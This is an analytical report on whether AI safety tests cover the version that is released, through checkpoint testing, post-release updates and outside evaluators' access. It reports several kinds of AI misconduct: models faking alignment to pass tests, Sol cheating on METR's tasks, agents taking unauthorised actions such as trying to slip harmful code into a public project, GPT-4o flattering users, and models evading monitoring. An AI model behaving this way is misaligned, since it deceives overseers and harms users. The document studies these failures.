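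Rare behaviour also raises a statistical problem, because a test in which it never appears can only put an upper limit on its rate. Suppose Larkspur gives checkpoint A 3,000 independent chances to delete a user's files without permission, and A never does. If A's true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. Larkspur can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%.

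It is much harder to find out whether checkpoint B is worse. If A's rate is 0.1% and B's is 0.2%, Larkspur should expect about three cases from A and six from B in 3,000 trials each, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, and accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The usual formula for the number of trials per version is

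*(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) ÷ (0.002 − 0.001)²*

which comes to about 23,500. Larkspur would need almost eight times as many trials of each checkpoint as it used to set the original limit.

A large developer can run that many tests if a computer grades them. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol, which used 54,218 coding tasks, was easily large enough to detect a doubling from 0.1%. An outside group with three days of access would struggle to do the same. The tests also have to vary, because 3,000 versions of one scenario reveal little about how a model behaves in others.

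Larkspur could still set a margin for this behaviour. If it would accept a rate of 1%, its limit of 0.1% would leave room for a tenfold increase. But it would need some reason to believe that later training could not increase the rate by more than that, and there is no measure like effective compute for predicting how much more often a model will delete files.

Evidence about capability can sometimes make up for this. A co-author of Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4 did not think the model was secretly pretending to be well behaved, because it seemed unable to do so without being given details of its situation and revealing the pretence in its written reasoning. If a model cannot deceive its testers even when it tries, a moderate change in its willingness to try matters less, and the developer can instead allow a safety margin for changes in its ability. Similarly, METR thinks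 the limited capability of current models does more than their alignment to contain the risk of losing control of them. It expects alignment to matter more as capability improves, which would make evidence about capability a less useful substitute.

### Objections to relying on a margin

Larkspur's 10-point allowance for later gains can fairly be called a guess, because it wasn't derived from the test. Larkspur could improve the guess by testing old models at the same stage of development and again at release. If its last five models had gained 2, 5, 3, 7 and 4 points between the two tests, an allowance of 10 would be reasonable for another model trained in the same way. It would be much less reasonable if Larkspur had just adopted a new method of reinforcement learning. Under METR's template for company safety policies, developers forecast how much training compute their models would need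 to exceed a set of cautious thresholds. These forecasts can also fail when training methods change.

Even testing the exact model that ships leaves some guesswork, because users will find better prompts and build better tools after the launch, and attackers may train a stolen or downloadable model further. Anyone deciding whether a model is safe to release has to allow for those gains in capability. A developer that relies on tests of an earlier checkpoint needs a larger allowance, because the model was trained further after the tests.

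Margins also shrink as models improve. There is room for almost any late change when a model scores 5 out of 50, but for hardly any when it scores 45. Some recent models have little room left. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cybersecurity, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, and OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach its Critical threshold. More capable models can also be harder to measure. METR found that Sol's possible time horizon went beyond the range that METR's tasks could reliably measure.

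A safety margin is meant to run out when earlier results can no longer be relied on. The developer must then test the release candidate itself or add the safeguards that a dangerous model would need. If it adds the safeguards, it no longer has to show that the model is below the threshold, but it does have to show that the safeguards work. It should run those tests on the version it ships, because late training can easily weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests.

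A developer under pressure might change the test or threshold that triggers an alarm. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic could replace a test that had raised the alarm if a thorough analysis showed that the test was too cautious and the model was not close to being dangerous. Google can similarly change an alert threshold if it finds that a model is still far from the dangerous level. Both rules make sense, because a badly designed test should not block a safe model indefinitely. But the company that wants to release the model also decides whether the test was too cautious, so an outside check is most valuable when it makes that decision.

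A short retest of the later version would catch some unexpected gains, and recent evidence suggests that a few tests can measure much of a model's general ability. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two underlying numbers for each model explained more than 90% of the variation on the benchmarks that models shared. With scores from just five benchmarks, their method predicted a model's other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. If a new checkpoint's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks have barely changed, its scores on most of the others probably haven't changed much either.

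However, half of the predictions missed by more than 3.93 points, and Larkspur's whole allowance is only 10. The method also bases its predictions on how abilities usually rise and fall together across models. If Larkspur spends two weeks training a model to find security flaws, its hacking score could rise while its science and mathematics scores stay the same. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that running a benchmark can still show where a model fails.

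General benchmarks are even less informative about refusals and honesty. Google's rule for later versions has this weakness because it requires a new critical capability assessment only when a model has become more capable. A version that became less honest but no more capable would not require one. A developer can reduce the problem by choosing retests based on what it changed, such as checking refusals after compressing the weights. It should also rerun a random selection of the other tests, because the side effects of training are often unexpected.

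### Revising a model until it passes

Passing the tests can mean little even when the developer releases the exact checkpoint that passed, because the developer may have revised the model until it did. This was nostalgebraist's objection to the process Anthropic described in the system card for Claude 4.

Nostalgebraist worried that such a process could let through a model that understood it was being tested and hid its real aims, or one that had learned to behave well only in the tested situations. A company could also release the first checkpoint that happened to pass, even though nearly identical checkpoints often failed similar tests.

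Testing more faulty checkpoints makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Suppose a checkpoint with a serious fault has a 10% chance of passing Larkspur's deception test. If Larkspur tests one such checkpoint, it will probably catch the fault. If it tests ten, and their results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Larkspur could then ship that checkpoint unchanged and truthfully report that the released model had passed. A company that tested one early checkpoint once, and left a wide margin, might have better evidence.

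Two people who co-wrote Anthropic's assessment disputed parts of this account. They said the testers had kept looking for new ways to provoke bad behaviour instead of relying on a fixed set of questions, and that when the team had used one test heavily in training, it gave more weight to others. They also said the assessment was never meant to prove that the model was safe. But one of them accepted that a developer that revises a model until its best testers can no longer provoke bad behaviour will eventually face much the same problem. The other said Anthropic had not deliberately kept any test unused until the end.

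One co-author also valued results from earlier versions because Opus 4 would very probably have made a visible mistake during development if it had been hiding bad intentions, and testers saw no sign of this in early snapshots. A developer that tested only the finished model would not have this evidence. This evidence is weaker if training has taught the model to stop making visible mistakes, and METR now recommends examining whether a developer's training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment.

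If Larkspur held back a second deception test, a faulty checkpoint that had passed the first by chance would have only a 10% chance of passing the second. As nostalgebraist acknowledged, this gets harder if the model fails, because Larkspur will presumably try to fix it, and the second test will then have guided training too. Larkspur would then need a third test for the repaired model. New questions also wouldn't expose a model that can tell when it is being tested, since it could behave well on those too.

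## Changes made after release under the same model name

The tested and released versions can also differ because a developer changes a model after launch but keeps its name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), dated 4 May, gives safety results for ChatGPT's most-used model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company updated the model on 28 May to make its answers easier to read and less cluttered with bullet points. It made the change both in ChatGPT and in the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model. Tech Dev Notes' *GPT-5.5 Instant Update (2026-06-24)* (2026) records a second update four weeks later, intended to help the model follow complex instructions and keep track of long conversations. A customer who read the May card in July would have seen scores that OpenAI measured before either update.

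OpenAI's older models had apparently changed too. In the card, OpenAI compares GPT-5.5 Instant with the latest versions of its predecessors and notes that the predecessors' scores may differ slightly from those published at launch.

### Where a released model can change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) divides changes after release into three layers. Changes to the model layer alter the weights, for example through further post-training or quantization. Changes to the system layer alter other parts of the deployed system, such as the system prompt, filters, routing or inference budget. The surface layer covers differences between the places where people use the model, such as a chatbot and an API.

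New weights often reach customers through an alias. According to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, the company typically moves its aliases to a new version of a model within a week of that version's release, and it recommends pinned versions for finished products. "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated version of that model, but "claude-sonnet-4-6" always refers to the same weights, because Anthropic dropped dates from its pinned identifiers starting with the 4.6 generation.

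Pinning a model version keeps only part of the deployed system unchanged. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to change the weights or configuration behind an identifier, but it may change the request router, the safety filters and the software that selects each word. It tells customers that if a pinned model behaves unexpectedly, such a change is the most likely cause.

Filters matter most where the model is weak. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant without its outer safeguards, using deliberately difficult conversations. The model avoided forbidden sexual content in 80.6% of them, compared with 85.7% for its predecessor. OpenAI relies on an additional safeguard to keep graphic erotic content from users, and it adjusts its safeguards after launch. If it loosened this safeguard by mistake, the published score would still be correct, but users would see more of the forbidden content.

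Changing the inference budget, the computing power a model uses per answer, doesn't always make evaluation results out of date. OpenAI serves GPT-5.5 Instant at low effort, but it tested the model at the "xhigh" effort setting before rating it as "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI could later give customers more computing power per answer without exceeding what it had tested.

Many customers buy a model from a cloud host instead of from its developer, and the host can make its own changes. Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's Azure adds a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have. Together AI serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq, a competing host, does not disclose what precision it uses. Hosts also retire models on different dates. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service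 listed it until 10 September.

Chatbot users have less control than API customers over which model version they use. According to *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, OpenAI has moved old ChatGPT conversations to equivalent models in the GPT-5.5 family, so someone who reopens one may get answers from a newer model.

### What developers disclose about changes

Abraham and Bucknall examined how much outsiders can find out about such changes. They scored nine developers that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions, such as whether customers can pin a version, whether the developer's changelog covers changes in behaviour, and whether its safety report names the exact version tested. They also scored seven cloud hosts on four questions.

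One author scored the nine developers using public documents and ordinary API access. The other author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but did not score the developers independently. When all nine developers scored zero on a question, the team searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

The developers scored 16.4 out of 37 points on average, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. Cohere scored 22, but its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because two questions did not apply to Cohere, which had no chatbot. The table gives the main results.

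| Practice | Developers |
|---|---|
| Use version numbers or dates in model identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Keep a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Document an identifier that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| List which version each alias currently points to | 2 of 9 |
| Point out safety-relevant changes in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Name the exact version tested in the safety report | 1 of 9 |
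| Disclose which exact version the chatbot is running | 0 of 7 |
| Let outsiders match the served model to its safety report | 0 of 9 |

These counts are more informative than the average score, which depends heavily on how developers retire old models. Questions about retirement, such as how many days' notice customers get, are worth up to 12 points, compared with 7 for linking safety tests to the version on sale. A developer could therefore improve its score considerably without helping anyone find out which model it tested.

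Most changelogs cover new models and prices better than changes to existing models. Only three or four of the nine developers document changes in the behaviour of particular versions (the paper gives both numbers). Of the developers that have a chatbot, only Mistral lists the chatbot's updates in its changelog for API customers.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and its changelog lists ten releases under that name over 19 months. DeepSeek kept the name so that customers' software would continue to work. A business that built a product on deepseek-chat in 2024 and never edited its code would have used a series of different models, and any safety test it ran at the start would soon have been out of date. DeepSeek documented the changes in its release notes, but the business would have known about them only if it read the notes.

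The study measures disclosure, so it cannot show how often developers change their weights or make silent updates. Even a developer with a high score might adjust its filters every week without telling anyone. Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score is not evidence of misconduct, and a developer with a low score might never change a model after release. Meta restricted access to its API, so they could observe it only partly. A second scorer might also have judged some borderline cases differently.

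The gaps do not seem to be due to a lack of technology. Together AI publishes the precision of the models it hosts, and Replicate, another host, gives each deployed model an identifier computed from its contents. Abraham and Bucknall propose fixed triggers for disclosing changes and repeating tests. They also note that six of the nine developers have terms that could discourage outside benchmarking.

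### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

Developers have described a few changes in detail after they went wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI introduced a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

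OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and safety tests looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users. Staff who specialise in model behaviour also talked to the model. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. The automated results generally looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

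None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI considered holding back the update because of their impressions, but released it because users had responded well. It later described this as the wrong call.

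The fault probably came from several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One of them rewarded the model for answers that ChatGPT users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' preference for agreement would also have made the A/B test misleading, since people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly.

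The identity norm alone would not have prevented this failure, because OpenAI tested the combined update as a launch candidate and nothing in its account suggests that it shipped a different version. The equivalence norm would have helped only if OpenAI had thought to compare the two versions for flattery. OpenAI also disclosed the change poorly. It expected the change to be subtle, did not announce it proactively and gave too little detail in its release notes.

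OpenAI noticed the problem within days. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promised to announce even subtle updates.

OpenAI also promised to treat faults such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely or when A/B tests looked good. It blocked one in September 2026, cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra even though the model was reportedly less lazy than its predecessor (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*).

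### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed its system prompt so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then commented on "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects, such as business software. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a statement in which xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its usual review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

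xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. It also set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok began posting antisemitic messages. This time the cause was a software update on the night of 7 July that unexpectedly restored outdated instructions. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

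xAI removed parts of the instructions to find the cause. It blamed three passages, including one that described Grok as unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the instruction about tone led Grok to go along with hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused. Testing the weights before launch would not have exposed either incident, because instructions that xAI added afterwards caused them.

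The published prompts did not help outsiders much either. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found that the "politically correct" line did not appear in xAI's published prompt history. The company copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and he recommended updating the public copy automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt. Since the line came from outdated code, xAI's staff may not have realised that the line was in use.

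### Faults in serving Claude

A model's answers can get worse even when its developer changes neither the weights nor the prompt. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three engineering faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and initially affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic among its servers, which unintentionally made the fault worse. At the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. The fault was rarer on Amazon Bedrock, where the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18%.

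The other two faults affected the software that picks each token (a word or part of a word) from the model's most probable candidates. One occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been rare, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. The other caused a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens to sometimes return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until August, when Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

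Anthropic's tests missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users had been complaining since early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, marks it as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of high demand. It began to develop more sensitive tests and to run them continuously on the systems customers use.

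Similar problems returned in 2026, this time because of changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium to shorten waiting times. It reversed the change on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March, it tried to save time by deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug made the software delete reasoning at every later step as well, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
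- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. It removed the line four days later.

Anthropic had told users about the first change within the product. Anthropic had also tested the new prompt line for several weeks and found no loss of quality. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic had added the line on the day it launched Opus 4.7, so people who first tried that model in Claude Code used it with a prompt that made it worse at coding. Customers who used the same weights through the API were unaffected.

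### Quick repairs and ways to limit the damage

Changes after release can also fix problems, and developers ended most of these incidents by making another change. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery with a new system prompt before it could restore the old version. xAI also fixed two faults in Grok 4 soon after its launch in July 2025. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the internet and picked up a meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk thought. xAI changed the prompts and published the new text, as Willison (2025) reported.

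Security is another reason to move quickly. Once a working jailbreak is public, anyone can copy it. If Larkspur had to repeat its three weeks of tests before adjusting a filter, attackers could use the jailbreak in the meantime. Some faults also appear only after release, however long the tests take. OpenAI said that real-world use helps it find subtle problems, such as changes in tone, and learn which matter most to users.

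Version pinning protects a business from unexpected changes to the weights, so it can test one version, build a product on it and move to a newer version when ready. But pinned weights keep their faults, and a business that stays on an old version misses any improvements to the model's own refusals. Anthropic compromises by keeping the weights fixed while still being able to update the safety filters for everyone. This leaves customers exposed to mistakes in the parts that can change. For example, pinning would not have protected them from the serving faults of 2025, which were not caused by the weights.

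A developer can also release an update in stages, giving it to a small group first and watching for problems. This works well for faults that affect many answers but can miss those that affect few. Suppose Larkspur's users normally give a thumbs-down to 2% of answers, and to 10% of answers affected by some fault. If the fault affects 16% of answers, as Anthropic's routing error did at its worst, the overall rate rises to 3.28%. By the standard sample-size formula, Larkspur would need about 2,500 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If the fault affects only 0.8% of answers, the rate rises to 2.064%, and Larkspur would need about 760,000 answers from each.

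A company with millions of users can collect that many answers, but the answers help only if the company measures the right thing. OpenAI first gave the flattering version of GPT-4o to a small group, and the group liked it. Anthropic was also already testing changes on small groups before the faults of 2025. After the problems with Claude Code, it promised to release risky changes more gradually, observe them for longer and run a broad set of tests on every change to the tool's system prompt.

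If a fault gets through anyway, the developer can roll the model back to an earlier version, provided it has kept that version ready to run. OpenAI still needed about a day to restore the old GPT-4o without causing new problems. Noticing the fault often takes longer. OpenAI took about two days after finishing its rollout to notice its fault, and Anthropic did not begin to fix its routing error until 4 September, 30 days after the error began. A rollback also cannot undo what has already happened, such as an impulsive decision that the model encouraged or dangerous instructions that someone has saved.

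## What developers and outside evaluators report about the version tested

To judge whether a model's safety results still apply, a customer needs to know which version the developer tested. Some developers state in the system card that they tested the final checkpoint, some write only that the tested version was "near-final", and others do not address the question. Outside evaluators publish their own accounts, but they have often tested an earlier version than the developer did.

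### The version behind a developer's own results

Anthropic tests many snapshots of a model during training. According to the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it bases its final judgement of risk on the release candidate's capabilities and the trend across earlier snapshots. The trend can show whether the model's abilities are still rising, which the last score alone cannot. Suppose Larkspur's release candidate scores 42 on its hacking test, where the danger threshold is 50. If the three previous snapshots scored 30, 34 and 38, a little more training could bring the model close to the threshold. If they also scored 42, the model's hacking ability has probably levelled off.

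A developer that tests several checkpoints also has to decide which score to publish. Anthropic reports the final snapshot's score by default, but for some results it has reported the highest score that any checkpoint reached. This is cautious for dangerous capabilities, because the highest score is unlikely to understate what the released model can do. It would be a poor choice for refusals, where the highest score makes the model look best. Readers also can't tell from a maximum alone which checkpoint produced it, or whether the developer ran the test on the release candidate. OpenAI created a similar problem when it pooled red teamers' results from several o3 checkpoints.

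xAI has become more precise. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) attributes every result to a "near-final release checkpoint". Seven months later, in April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gave results for the "final deployed checkpoint unless otherwise stated". Readers of the newer card do not have to guess how much xAI's own results would have changed with the last few days of training.

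Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several agents working together. xAI tested the single agent unless it stated otherwise, so readers have to check which mode each result covers. The two modes gave similar results where xAI tested both. For example, users' jailbreaks succeeded 1% of the time against the single agent and 2% against the group. But xAI measured dangerous capabilities only in the single agent, which solved 53% of the hacking puzzles in Cybench. A group of agents might solve more, just as OpenAI's Pro models can do better than the Thinking versions with the same weights.

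The older card shows that the system prompt can matter more than the exact checkpoint. Grok 4 Fast gave dishonest answers to 47% of questions in MASK, an honesty test. When xAI added a short instruction to be truthful, the rate fell to 21%. xAI writes in one part of the card that it uses this kind of instruction in Grok 4 Fast, but in another that the deployed system prompt contains no explicit instruction against deception. A customer therefore would not know which rate to expect even if xAI had tested the final weights.

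The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, noted in its 2025 index that four of the eight companies had run their final rounds of safety tests on the version they released. The table combines the index's entries with the newer cards from Anthropic and xAI.

| Developer and model | Version behind the safety results |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Final snapshots unless specified, with some biology results from an earlier one |
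| xAI, Grok 4.20 | Final deployed checkpoint unless stated otherwise |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Released version in the final rounds |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Released version in the final rounds |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No note in the index |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No note in the index |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No note in the index |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | No note in the index |

A company without a note may still have tested the released version, and the last six rows describe models from 2025, so practice may have changed. The note is also a poor guide to how thoroughly a company tests, and thorough tests of a slightly older checkpoint can be more informative than a few tests of the released one. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, received a note although the institute found no mention of tests for cybersecurity, automated AI research or scheming. Google did not receive one, although the institute described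 its tests in all three areas, including one in which Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks.

The phrase "final rounds" also allows for earlier rounds on other versions. GPT-5 received the note even though METR had begun testing it four weeks before launch. A developer can truthfully say that it tested the released version without giving an identifier that customers could compare with the model they are using. That helps explain why Abraham and Bucknall found that only one developer in nine named the exact version in its safety report.

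### New documents for later versions

OpenAI sometimes publishes a new safety document when it updates a model. Its list of system cards, *Deployment safety*, includes an addendum for an update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026. A separate document covers October updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI also documented GPT-6.1 Terra, a separately named model, in an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card.

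A dated addendum makes it easier to match a result to an update, but addenda can spread the evidence across several documents. Someone who wants to know how GPT-6 Luna behaves may have to read the original card and two later documents. If a developer repeats only some of its tests after an update, readers also need to know which older results it still relies on.

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release, explaining how the new model changes the company's most recent Risk Report. For a model that does not advance the frontier, it may skip the most laborious tests, such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Anthropic considers such trials unlikely to change its assessment. Skipping them saves effort for models that matter more, but it relies on Anthropic judging correctly, without running the trials, that the new model is no more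 dangerous.

xAI does not promise in either of its two cards to run new tests when it changes a model or its system prompt. This omission is notable given the 2025 incidents with Grok's instructions.

OpenAI has also added checks before release. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes different protections for three stages. During research, OpenAI contains a model in isolated test environments. When staff begin to use the model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. Once customers have it, OpenAI guards against misuse and misalignment on a larger scale. The company requires a review before a model moves to the next stage.

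Use by staff can reveal faults that short tests miss. OpenAI, for example, caught incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol through internal monitoring and shared them with METR. But this evidence is about the version that staff used. If Larkspur's employees work with checkpoint A for two weeks while another team trains checkpoint B, reviewers will have two weeks of evidence about A before release and perhaps none about B. Larkspur could move its employees to B for the last few days, or release A instead. A second review is a natural time to make this choice, provided the reviewers ask which checkpoint each piece of evidence came from.

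### What outside evaluators receive

Outside evaluators have seldom had the final version. The table gives some examples in order of release.

| Model | Evaluator | Version received |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | An earlier checkpoint |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | An early version |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Not named by xAI | An early snapshot |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints |
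| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | The final checkpoint and a "railfree" version |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | A "near-final, representative version" |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | METR | A snapshot that METR calls "Model 3 Early" |

METR had unusually good access to Sol, including the model's raw chain of thought, OpenAI's guide to setting up the software in which the model works as a coding agent, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR tested the right version, but Sol cheated so often that METR could not measure its time horizon reliably.

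METR (2026) evaluated an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on 23 September, 47 days before Anthropic released the model on 9 November. METR concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It also thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. The first conclusion very probably holds for the released model too, because more training usually makes a model more capable. The second is less certain, because the released model may be able to do things that the snapshot could not.

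Four days before Anthropic released the model, METR also published a broader assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using far more internal information. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's estimate as a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate covers the company's work as a whole, so it depends less on the snapshot that METR tested. It is also close to a limit Anthropic has used. In the 5.1 card, Anthropic placed the model below its threshold for automated research partly because it had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 was still below the threshold.

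An early checkpoint can also distort a comparison between two models. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model generally did better than an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview. Some of the difference may be because the checkpoint lacked training that Mythos Preview received after METR tested it. METR also based its conclusion on Mythos 5 having solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve.

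An outside evaluation can depend heavily on information from the developer. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and complemented this with its own tests. An evaluator working this way needs to ask which snapshot produced the developer's scores, as well as which snapshot it has been given.

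Early access causes more problems when outsiders test refusals or honesty, because late training can change these more easily than capability. xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 to test for refusals, deception and scheming. xAI does not name the evaluators or report their findings in the card, so readers cannot compare the early version's behaviour with xAI's results for the final one. The early access may still have been useful to xAI, which had time to fix any problems the evaluators found.

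Evaluators do not always control what they publish about their access. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on Sol. METR understood this review to be a check for confidential information and said it did not change its conclusions as a result. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. For Mythos 5.1, METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

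Outside evaluators sometimes don't get to test a model before its release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports one such case. It also describes an earlier UK AISI test with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions across ten of the 122 runs, and Mythos 5 accounted for most of these actions. One agent tried to slip harmful code into a public software project, but a person rejected it. Anthropic later paused some outside cybersecurity tests and tightened its controls. Giving outside evaluators a more realistic system with fewer safeguards can make their results more informative, but it can also make the test more dangerous.

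OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will assess the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The plan includes a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and discussions with employees. Evaluators who stay at a company could in principle follow a model from one checkpoint to the next. METR had argued in its report on Sol that traditional pre-release testing cannot determine whether training is teaching models to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

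### Standards for describing the tested version

Two sets of guidelines ask for clearer information about versions. The first, *STREAM (ChemBio)* by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), proposes a standard for how developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers the quality of the report, not the quality of the tests, so a developer could meet it with a complete description of weak tests on an old checkpoint.

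Item 3(i) of the standard asks whether the report specifies "the exact model version(s) tested". Several other items help readers interpret the answer:

- Item 1(ii) asks what results would show that a model has, or lacks, a worrying capability.
- Item 3(ii) asks which safety measures were active during the test and how the testers adapted to them.
- Item 3(iii) asks how the testers drew out the model's full ability.
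- Item 4(i) asks for representative figures, such as the mean or maximum.
- Item 4(ii) asks how many times the developer ran the test and how uncertain the result is.

The most useful answer to item 3(i) would identify the snapshot behind each score, state whether it is the released one and, if it is not, describe the training done between the two. A developer that writes only "Mythos 5.1" beside a score has named the product without identifying the snapshot. If it writes "an earlier snapshot", readers learn that the tested version differs from the released one, but not by how much.

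Anthropic's biology results for Mythos 5.1 are a good test of item 3(i), because Anthropic gives two different accounts in the card of which snapshots it tested. In its summary of findings, it writes that it ran all the evaluations in the section on the final snapshot. Two pages later, it says it used several snapshots, including an earlier helpful-only one. Refusals tended to lower the scores on some tests, so Anthropic took several of those scores from the helpful-only snapshot.

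| Test | Version, from Anthropic's description | Does it satisfy item 3(i)? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to obtain a virus, in two long tasks | Final snapshot or earlier helpful-only one | Unclear |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | Final snapshot or earlier helpful-only one | Unclear |
| Developing attack scenarios with experts | "Generally" the earlier helpful-only snapshot | Partly |
| Designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered virus shells will work | Final snapshot | Yes |

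Anthropic calls the earlier snapshot "representative" but gives no date or identifier for it in this description. The missing detail could matter for the two long tasks, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, because Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. If the 0.81 came from the earlier snapshot, the released model might score above or below 0.80.

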